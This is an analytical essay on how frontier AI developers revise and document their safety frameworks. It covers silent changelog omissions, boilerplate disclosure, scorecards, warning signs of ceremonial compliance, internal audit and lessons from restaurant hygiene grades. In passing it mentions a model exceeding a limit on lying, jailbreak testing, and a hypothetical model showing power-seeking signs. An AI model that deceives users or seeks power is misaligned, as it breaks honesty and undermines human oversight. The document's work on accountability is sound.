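Arguments about whether an AI company kept a promise often depend on the exact wording of its safety framework, which companies change often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Anyone can compare two versions, but most readers will rely on the company's own account of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much companies leave out of these accounts.

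### Counting the changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered the published frameworks of 12 developers and each company's own account of its revisions, in the form of changelogs, announcements or redlines (copies with every edit marked). Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, ranging in strength from "must" to "may".

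A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a promise without changing its force doesn't count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

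| Category | What the company changed | What it told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta had promised not to release a model it rated "High", and now allowed itself to deploy one with mitigations | That the measure had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Microsoft would discuss improving its framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six | That it was adjusting "the update cadence" |
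| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing, in a changelog of twelve items |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

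xAI never published an account of its changes, so the rate is undefined for its four pairs of versions. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of them, partially announced 134, and left 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. For about a third of the changes, the company named the general area and left readers to find the change themselves.

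These figures depend on how many commitments one divides a framework into. If a company describes a whole section in one vague line, splitting that section into more commitments raises the rate. When Zhu counted by section instead, the rate was 49% on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

### What the companies left out

Long accounts were not much more complete than short ones. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced on the strict reading. It explained at length its decision to drop its promise to pause, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind, with a list of 358 words, left the smallest share of changes unannounced on the strict reading, 48%. Companies that listed more separate items tended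 to leave fewer changes unannounced, though eight pairs are too few to say how strong this relationship is.

Some companies changed their safety frameworks without explanation. xAI had set a 50% limit on lying for its models, which Grok Code Fast 1 then exceeded. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit in its framework with a general statement about accepting or rejecting risks. Meta replaced its framework file in early 2025 without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, and the replacement covered only models that exceeded them.

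Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This doesn't quite mean that the frameworks got weaker overall, because companies also added 173 new commitments, and including those lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. These counts also don't measure the importance of each change, and abandoning one promise to halt development could matter more than adding a dozen promises about paperwork.

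No other human checked Zhu's coding, which is an obvious weakness. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis about the result. The other coders were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When Zhu re-examined the cases on which these coders had disagreed, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Only the strict figure therefore seems fairly reliable. We also can't tell whether 64% is unusually high, because the study has no comparison with how other industries, such as banking or pharmaceuticals, revise their policies.

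### Whether the silence points to decoupling

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were unannounced. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, in which specialization keeps people from seeing the whole. If changelog writers didn't know about every edit, they would presumably miss strengthenings as often as weakenings. A company trying to keep outsiders' approval would publicize what it had added more than what it had loosened. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to mislead, and accepts that the writers may have just been enthusiastic about the new measures.

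The difference nearly vanishes on the lenient reading, under which companies did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They were more likely to refer to a weakening vaguely, as Microsoft did when it "adjusted" its schedule. Companies may well do this to soften bad news, but Zhu's coders also disagreed most about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. When two more models classified a sample of cases, their agreement with Zhu's classification fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

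Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which weakened, removed or moved 23 commitments in two revisions and clearly announced none of those changes. For example, it had defined a threshold for AI research as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. It changed this to acceleration from "historical rates" and told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without DeepMind's two revisions, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were unannounced.

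Zhu's significance test for the gap (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog. Zhu declines to rely on this kind of test elsewhere in the study for that reason. The pattern across revisions is more persuasive. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight, but OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings to compare, and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four.

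We would also expect a company protecting its reputation to be quietest about its most embarrassing retreats. The record is mixed. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, Meta announced that it might release "High" models, and OpenAI announced that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor did. But in 2024, Anthropic had replaced an earlier commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and it left that change out of its changelog. Across all the companies, 53% of changes to what happens after a worrying result were unannounced, compared with 78% of changes to internal governance. This pattern is at least as consistent with people writing up the changes they had argued about and forgetting the minor ones.

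Part of the gap may be accidental, because someone who summarizes a revision by reading only the new version will notice a new rule but not a missing one. Consistent with this, 74% of removals were unannounced, compared with 68% of changes that weakened a commitment but kept it in the document. But 68% is still well above the 52% for strengthenings, so missed deletions can't explain the whole gap.

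The changelogs' tendency to omit changes that weaken commitments is some evidence for decoupling, but not much. Earlier drafts of the changelogs would be better evidence, because they might show whether someone described such a change plainly and someone else removed the description.

### A duty to list every change

California already requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must add a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet both duties with general statements like those that left so many changes unidentified. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge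 the law's effect, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would especially help auditors, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with the current framework will not notice a promise that the company quietly removed last year.

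Anthropic has come closest to this by publishing redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu examined one of the redlined revisions and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Read strictly, Anthropic's written summaries of that revision do not mention two of the five.

Zhu's own evidence seems to contradict Zhu's claim that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. A redline doesn't separate important edits from corrected commas, and for two of the five changes it didn't show the direction of the change. A company could meet the duty in form by marking hundreds of edits and leaving readers to find the important ones. It would be better to require both a redline and a short list of the important edits, since readers could use the redline to check that the list was complete.

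The old versions also have to stay available so that readers can check what changed. Anthropic publishes a changelog covering four versions of its compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers can't verify the changes it lists.

Requiring companies to list changes to their safety frameworks would make any weakening easier to notice, but wouldn't prevent it. That would help only if someone were prepared to object.

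### How researchers measure standard wording

A framework can also stay vague from one version to the next, or use phrases that would suit any company. Research on this kind of writing is much more advanced in finance. Since 2005, American public companies have had to describe their most significant risks in their annual reports, and critics have complained ever since that the descriptions are boilerplate.

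*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures how specific the wording is with a program that counts names of people, places and organizations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divides the count by the total number of words. "We depend on a supplier" scores zero, while "we buy 40% of our chips from Samsung" scores well. In 14,865 annual reports, about five words in every hundred were specific. The measure agreed moderately well with accounting students' ratings of a sample of the texts (a correlation of 0.51).

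Share prices moved more when a company published a more specific report. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity went with only 0.08 percentage points of extra movement, compared with an average movement of 4% over the three days measured. Hope and colleagues also applied the companies' 2006 specificity scores to the years 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no relationship with share price movements. This makes it less likely that companies with more specific reports simply had more volatile shares.

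They also looked at analysts at Morgan Stanley, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation alongside their main forecast. A wide gap between the two should indicate to investors that the main forecast could be badly wrong. The gap was a reliable indicator only for companies with specific risk disclosures, which suggests that the analysts had learned something from them.

It's hard to know how far this applies to AI. Companies that spent heavily on research wrote less specifically, perhaps to keep information from competitors. The effect on share prices appeared only among companies that reported no research spending. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research, so that effect may not apply to them, and some of the vagueness in their frameworks may protect trade secrets instead of hiding a lack of substance.

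Vague wording that looks like boilerplate can also contain real news. In *Risk Factor Disclosures*, Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023) found that companies that updated their risk disclosures during the year had worse stock returns afterwards than companies that didn't. This was mainly because investors had underreacted to updates that were important but not very specific.

Companies may keep writing general disclosures, even if specific ones are more useful, because of how judges and regulators treat them. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) examines this explanation. American law protects companies from some lawsuits over failed forecasts if they gave investors meaningful warnings, and Congress intended to exclude boilerplate. But according to the paper's 2018 draft, judges were less likely to find warnings inadequate if they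 were longer and less specific. A general warning covers more of the things that might go wrong. One court approved a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language that another court had accepted.

The draft also measured standardization, meaning how much of a company's wording is shared with others in its industry. This differs from specificity, because a company can be vague in its own words. The securities regulator was less likely to query risk disclosures that resembled those of other companies, so copying reduces a company's legal risk even if it doesn't help readers. Four law professors also found copying when they studied what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a law firm's blog post on their paper, quotes them as finding "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures.

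Lawyers drafting AI safety frameworks face similar incentives. If a court or regulator accepts one company's framework, the next company may find it safest to copy its wording, even if the two companies' models and risks are different.

### Modern slavery statements

Britain's Modern Slavery Act is a closer parallel to California's law, because it requires large companies to publish statements about a serious harm but sets no clear standards for what they must say. The Act covers forced labour and human trafficking in supply chains, and it relies on public opinion to hold companies to account.

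Nersessian and Pachamanova (2022), in *Human Trafficking in the Global Supply Chain*, analysed more than 17,000 of these statements using software that groups words into topics when they often appear together. They found limited compliance with the Act. Many companies surrounded their statements with broader human rights language and stressed the involvement of senior leaders. The researchers interpreted this as an effort by the companies to improve their reputations.

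*Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022), a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, found that about one in ten companies had no modern slavery statement. Only a third of the published statements were clear and easy to read, and very long ones often contained boilerplate. The review covered 100 listed companies, according to FM magazine's *UK's FRC highlights reporting obligations on modern slavery*.

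Sorting words into topics shows what companies write about, but not how much they copied from each other or from their own statement the year before. The regulator's reviewers identified boilerplate by reading the statements. Neither piece of research compared the wording with conditions in the supply chains, so they don't establish whether companies with generic statements are more likely to buy from suppliers who use forced labour. Similarly, the studies of investors show that specific text is more informative, but not that the companies writing it manage their risks better.

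### Scores for frameworks and system cards

Reviewers of frontier AI documents mostly score them against lists of good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to twelve companies. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

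The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices combined would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. This last result fits Power's worry that an organization will concentrate on the risks already on its form.

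These scores date from 2025, and several of the companies have revised their frameworks since. In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had no published framework and received a D- or an F. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that companies rarely gave numerical thresholds.

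Both reviews rate Anthropic's framework the strongest and find large gaps in every framework. The reviews are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, took its framework criteria and some of its evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit whose staff wrote the earlier review, though the Institute's experts did their own grading.

The index also graded companies' risk assessments, using system cards among other evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. None of the companies had run a trial to test whether people with access to the models under review could do more harm than people without access. The earlier example of the biology exam lacked this direct measurement too. OpenAI also indicated that outside testers had finished their work only after the company had been using the model widely internally.

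The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, scores how much developers disclose about their models in general. According to Zhu, transparency improved at first and then declined across the editions up to 2025. The index records whether a company discloses a type of information at all, so a falling score suggests missing information rather than more boilerplate.

### What a score can't show

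The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims about themselves and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Even truthful documents don't show whether anyone acted on them. A reader scoring xAI's framework in August 2025 would have given it credit for a numerical limit on lying that did not stop a release a week later.

Specific wording has the same problem. A program that counts names and figures would probably have given a high score to the list of experts in BP's oil spill plan, even though the list included a professor who was already dead.

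Publishing a score also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that score well. A company with a score of 18% could get much closer to 54% in an afternoon by copying the best paragraphs from its competitors' frameworks. To find out whether anything else had changed, a reviewer would have to look at what the company did the next time a test result was worse than it had hoped.

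## Warning signs and how much each one shows

American prosecutors investigating a company often have to decide whether its rules against bribery or fraud were only a "paper program". The US Department of Justice gives them a list of questions in *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024), including several that a company can't answer by handing over a copy of its policy. These include whether the company has had any deals "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" because of compliance concerns, how many compliance staff have left, whether managers have refused their requests for resources, and whether the staff can get the data they need.

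Similar questions would be useful at frontier AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies govern their AI work, uses much the same criterion. It warns that new roles, committees and documents can become symbolic if they don't shape decisions about products and deployment.

### Eight signs and their innocent explanations

Each of these signs would be some evidence that a company's safety reports are ceremonial, but a careful company could also show any of them.

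| Sign | What to measure | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report has ever changed a decision | The share of worrying findings that led to a delay, a restriction or a new safeguard | Managers and the board; outsiders see only what the company announces | The models were safe |
| Reports appear at or after release | The dates of the results, the release decision and the report | Anyone can see when the report came out, but only insiders can date the decision | Managers saw the results weeks earlier |
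| The company files one document and uses another | Which document the papers for a release decision cite | Insiders; outsiders can compare the texts if both are public | The internal document is stricter |
| The company reinterprets a threshold once a model reaches it | The date and direction of each clarification | Anyone, if the company publishes dated versions | The original wording was unclear |
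| Numerical limits disappear | The limits in each version, compared with recent scores | Anyone who has the old versions | The test no longer measures the danger |
| The company never reports unfavourable results | The share of planned tests that appear in the report | Testers and outside evaluators | There were none, or the details would help attackers |
| The authors lack access or authority | Whether they see raw results, and how often managers overrule them | Staff and the board | Someone else has to make the final decision |
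| No one collects data on whether safeguards work | How often each safeguard fails, and when anyone last checked | Security staff and outside testers | The safeguard is new, or failures are too rare to count |

### Changed decisions and dates

A company with safe models would report few changed decisions even if it acted on every bad result. Suppose each release has a hypothetical 10% chance of producing results bad enough to justify a change of plan. A company that always responded to such results would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of changing nothing over five releases, and about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) over 20. An unbroken record of approvals is therefore weak evidence of decoupling after a few releases and becomes stronger as the number of releases grows.

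A better measure is how often the company acted on results that were not reassuring. Staff would need to write down what they expected before each test, because almost any result can seem unsurprising afterwards. A reviewer should also check how substantial each change was, since a company could count a reworded warning as a changed decision.

The publication date is easy to check but not very informative, because California allows companies to publish on the day of release, and even a careful company may do so. The date when the results reached the person who approved the release would be more useful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, contrasts documents that teams use to work out problems with documents completed afterwards just to meet a requirement. A system card's editing history should help show which kind it is. A conclusion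 written before the tests had finished would be a bad sign, though the team might innocently have filled in a template and meant to correct it.

### Documents and limits that change

OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one safety framework filed to comply with the law and another for internal use. Outsiders can compare the texts, but only the internal records of a release decision would show which framework staff used. If those records never mention the filed framework, it probably had no effect on the decision. That would matter less if the internal framework were stricter and staff followed it.

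Reinterpretation is easier to see from outside. OpenAI used the system card for a model that had triggered one of its cybersecurity requirements to explain what that requirement meant, and xAI said its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model that had exceeded it. One such case could be an honest correction, so it helps to look at several. If a company's original thresholds were as likely to be too lenient as too strict, five honest corrections would all make release easier only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But companies may have set strict early thresholds out of caution, in which case most honest corrections would loosen them.

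A change to a safety threshold is easier to judge when the company announces it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed two updated thresholds, one for automating AI research and the other for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Readers can then ask how close the company's latest models had come to the old thresholds.

A company may also have a good reason to drop a numerical limit, such as when every new model gets nearly full marks on the test. We would then expect it to adopt a harder test. xAI instead replaced its limit on lying with a general statement about accepting risks, which is more suspicious. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report a related worry about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. METR's policy director feared that abandoning "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling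 effect", in which risk rises gradually. Without a fixed threshold, no one ever has to say that a model has crossed it.

### Bad news, authority and evidence about safeguards

A reviewer could check whether a company is leaving out bad results by comparing its report with a list of planned tests that staff wrote before they knew the results. Published criticism also helps. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since.

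Anthropic gave METR non-public material for this review, which a company determined to hide all bad news would be unlikely to do. But the model was already on the market and METR accepted the conclusion, so the criticism did Anthropic little harm. A bad result shortly before a launch would be a harder test of the company's openness.

It is hard to tell from published rules whether safety staff have enough authority. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that a policy is unreliable if it lets the chief executive override safety recommendations. The concern is reasonable, but someone has to make the final decision, and a chief executive might never use the override. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's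 own safety thresholds. He found no clear statement in Anthropic's share prospectus of who has the final say over a release.

Companies can easily grant a power that nobody uses. A reviewer would learn more by asking how often safety staff have recommended against a release, and what happened next. If they never have, the reviewer could also ask whether they saw the raw results and whether they thought an objection would damage their careers.

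The last sign in the table mainly concerns means–ends decoupling. A company might add a safeguard after every worrying result and still not know whether any of its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of how to find out. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders combined. It compared an automated system with the outsiders' work on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and announced in October that it had met the goal. The comparison doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed, and Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it measured its system against results that its own staff hadn't produced.

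### A worked example with invented numbers

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it occurs at ceremonial companies than at coupled ones. Nobody has measured these rates for frontier AI, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have their own regime of frameworks, tests and reports, and that the regime is ceremonial in 300 of them and coupled in the other 700. Suppose also that 80% of the ceremonial companies publish their reports only on the day of release, compared with 40% of the coupled ones, and that 60% of the ceremonial companies have dropped a numerical limit soon after a model exceeded it, compared with 5% of the coupled ones.

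| Sign | Ceremonial companies with the sign | Coupled companies with the sign | Chance that a company with the sign is ceremonial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes on release day | 80% of 300 = 240 | 40% of 700 = 280 | 240 ÷ (240 + 280) = 46% |
| Dropped a limit after exceeding it | 60% of 300 = 180 | 5% of 700 = 35 | 180 ÷ (180 + 35) = 84% |

Release-day publication raises the chance that a company is ceremonial from 30% to about 46%, so the company is still more likely to be coupled. A dropped limit raises the chance from 30% to about 84%, even though fewer ceremonial companies have dropped a limit than publish on release day. The difference arises because release-day publication is only twice as common at ceremonial companies as at coupled ones, while a dropped limit is twelve times as common. A rare sign that coupled companies almost never show is therefore stronger evidence than a common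 one.

The absence of a warning sign lowers the chance that a company is ceremonial, but doesn't rule it out. A company that publishes well before release has a 12.5% chance of being ceremonial (60 ÷ 480), and one that has never dropped a limit in this way has a chance of about 15% (120 ÷ 785).

A company with both signs would have about a 91% chance of being ceremonial if the signs occurred independently within each group. But they may share a cause, such as a rushed launch, in which case the second sign would add less evidence. Someone who treats eight related signs as independent evidence will end up much too confident.

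The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 10% of the companies were ceremonial, a dropped limit would raise the chance that a company is ceremonial to 57% instead of 84%. People who disagree about how honest the industry is can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same sign.

Real signs are hard to place on this scale. Reinterpreting a threshold just after a model reaches it, always in the direction that permits release, is probably rare at coupled companies. Having two frameworks is probably common at coupled and decoupled companies alike, because the law gives careful companies a reason to separate them too. These are guesses, and examining the internal records of a sample of companies would be a much better guide.

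### When companies start to manage the signs

Companies will read any list of warning signs that prosecutors or regulators use. The law firm Winston & Strawn described the Justice Department's 2017 list as akin to a "how-to" guide. Such a list can lead a company to improve, for example if it reads that prosecutors ask whether compliance officers can speak to the board and then lets them do so. But another company could schedule a short quarterly meeting where nobody says anything important.

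In the worked example, suppose ceremonial companies learn that dropping a limit looks bad. They might keep the number in the framework and find an easier test, or never publish a number at all. If only 10% of them now show the sign, and 5% of coupled companies still do, finding it raises the chance that a company is ceremonial from 30% to 46%, compared with 84% before. Not finding it lowers the chance only to 29%, so a clean record is now almost no evidence that a company is coupled.

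Warning signs stay useful longer when the matching good behavior is hard to fake. A company can easily write a changelog, create a committee or report a minor fault. It gives up much more when it holds back a finished model while competitors release theirs, or refuses to sell a capability that customers want. But even a costly delay can mislead, because a company might blame safety testing for a delay caused by engineering problems, or announce a cautious launch date that it never intended to keep. Launch plans written before the test results would help expose both tricks.

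Giving outsiders access to internal information can also be hard to fake, if they are free to publish what they find. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A company whose safety regime was ceremonial would take a considerable risk by doing this.

The risk in letting a company redact an outside assessment depends on the terms. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said its aim was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to tell readers about the redactions. METR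 had much less redaction to disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from some exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has itself disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as equivalent to a bank regulator. But if Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, the public would probably find out, and few careful companies would do that.

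### What internal records could add

Outsiders can check publication dates, disappearing limits and many reinterpretations for themselves. For the other signs they need internal records or the cooperation of people who have seen them. Directors may be little better placed. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that senior managers, directors and many employees can't easily tell whether their own company follows its framework. They distinguish four kinds of evidence that a reviewer could use:

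- Structural information shows how the company means to govern itself, as in an organization chart.
- Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it puts its policies into effect.
- Operational information, such as staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures.
- Technical information comes from the models and computer systems themselves.

A company that complies only ceremonially could still produce excellent structural evidence. Interviews and system logs are more useful for most of the eight signs, because they can show what people did when a result was bad.

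An internal audit function can get this information to directors. It is a team inside the company that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board instead of to the executives. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have one. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust the head of risk's assessment of how dangerous a model is.

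Schuett argues that because pausing is so costly, staff have strong reasons to conclude that a model's safeguards are good enough, and they might comply with their framework only superficially. Internal auditors could detect this by attending the meetings where staff discuss test results, interviewing people and reading documents. They could also challenge a biased interpretation before the company acts on it, which an outsider reading the system card months later can't do.

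Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. Audits annoy busy people and can delay releases, although he thinks some delays would be in the company's interest. Executives can find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and an auditor who can't recognize a bad evaluation is of little use. He thinks the benefits outweigh these problems and recommends using outside auditors as well.

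Schuett also argues for internal audit on the grounds that setting up a team would signal that a company takes risk seriously, and might bring it legitimacy. But a company that wanted only the legitimacy could set up a weak team, a danger Schuett acknowledges, citing Power. The existence of an audit team is therefore weak evidence that a company takes risk seriously. It would be more informative to know whether the team had ever told the board something the executives didn't want it to hear.

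The scope of the audit matters as well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt a company least, because auditors mostly interview people and read documents. But they can miss a gap between what a company documents and what it does. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it had left known security flaws unpatched. An auditor who compared the documents with the servers could have found the gap.

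Staff may be willing to tell an auditor or a regulator what they haven't told their managers. Schuett describes a hypothetical engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and whose boss threatens to fire them if they speak up. An internal audit team could take the report to the board without making sensitive details public. But Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may also censor themselves, so a lack of complaints is hard to interpret. The Justice Department now has prosecutors ask whether companies use "practices that chill reporting", according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*.

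A subpoena can legally require a company to hand over evidence it would never volunteer, such as drafts and private messages. These could help distinguish deliberate decoupling from structural secrecy. But subpoenas usually come after something has gone wrong, and companies can resist them, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

An investigator or a board with limited time could start with the most recent test result that was worse than staff expected. The useful records would be the prediction made before the test, the message reporting the result to the decision-maker, and the release schedule before and after that message.

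## Disclosures that readers act on

Some laws make companies publish information about a danger so that customers, investors or neighbours can act on it. The pressure on the company then comes from these readers instead of from inspectors and fines. System cards also rely mostly on readers to apply pressure, since no official has to approve one before a model goes on sale. Researchers have studied the effects of such laws on restaurants, chemical plants and mines, with mixed results.

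### The action cycle

*What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009), describes successful disclosure as a cycle. Readers use the information in a choice they already face, such as where to have dinner. The company notices that they are choosing differently and changes its conduct to win them back. According to the scholars' research group, the Transparency Policy Project, the information has to become part of how both readers and companies routinely make decisions.

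A lot has to go right for this to happen. For example, a 2010 American law requires calorie counts on menus. A diner has to notice the number, know whether 900 calories is a lot, care about it as well as about taste and price, and have a lighter dish to order instead. The restaurant then has to see that orders have changed, work out why, and respond by cooking lighter food rather than by quoting the calories for half a portion.

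*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes failures at each of these points. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no real alternative. Companies may improve only the published number. Hospitals that have to publish some measures of patient safety, for instance, may neglect the others or discourage high-risk patients from coming. A requirement can also go out of date and become a costly routine that nobody uses, which makes the disclosure ceremonial for its readers.

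Some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had responded to the figures they had to publish, presumably because managers expected bad press. A disclosure may therefore have an effect even if nobody seems to read it, as long as managers think somebody might.

Weil and colleagues also argue that disclosure is a poor choice for governments when there is no agreed way to measure the danger, nobody can explain the risk clearly, or no agency can run the system. A ban may work better where some readers would accept a hazard that the public shouldn't have to bear.

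### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to have restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window, starting in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C. Inspectors had been visiting these restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

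In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the economists Jin and Leslie matched inspection scores to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once the cards were compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so the gap between an A and a C was worth roughly $17,000 a year. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%.

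Some of that rise came from how inspectors scored. After the cards appeared, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely ignored a small violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B. The Transparency Policy Project reports similar problems, with inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

To find out whether kitchens had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that compulsory cards had cut these admissions by 20%.

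This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure, and *Full Disclosure* used the grades as a model for other policies. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since Jin and Leslie published. Officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting grades.

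### An outbreak that had already begun to fade

Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding, and wanted to build on it in a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They became doubtful when they saw how erratic hospital admissions were, so they collected many more years of data. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades began. It peaked in about 1994, and its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, when the outbreak was already fading.

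Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but never graded its restaurants. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's own method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the method still produced an estimated fall of roughly a quarter in food-related admissions, about the same as for Los Angeles. They also found that the method wrongly assumed food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the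 effect of the grades disappeared.

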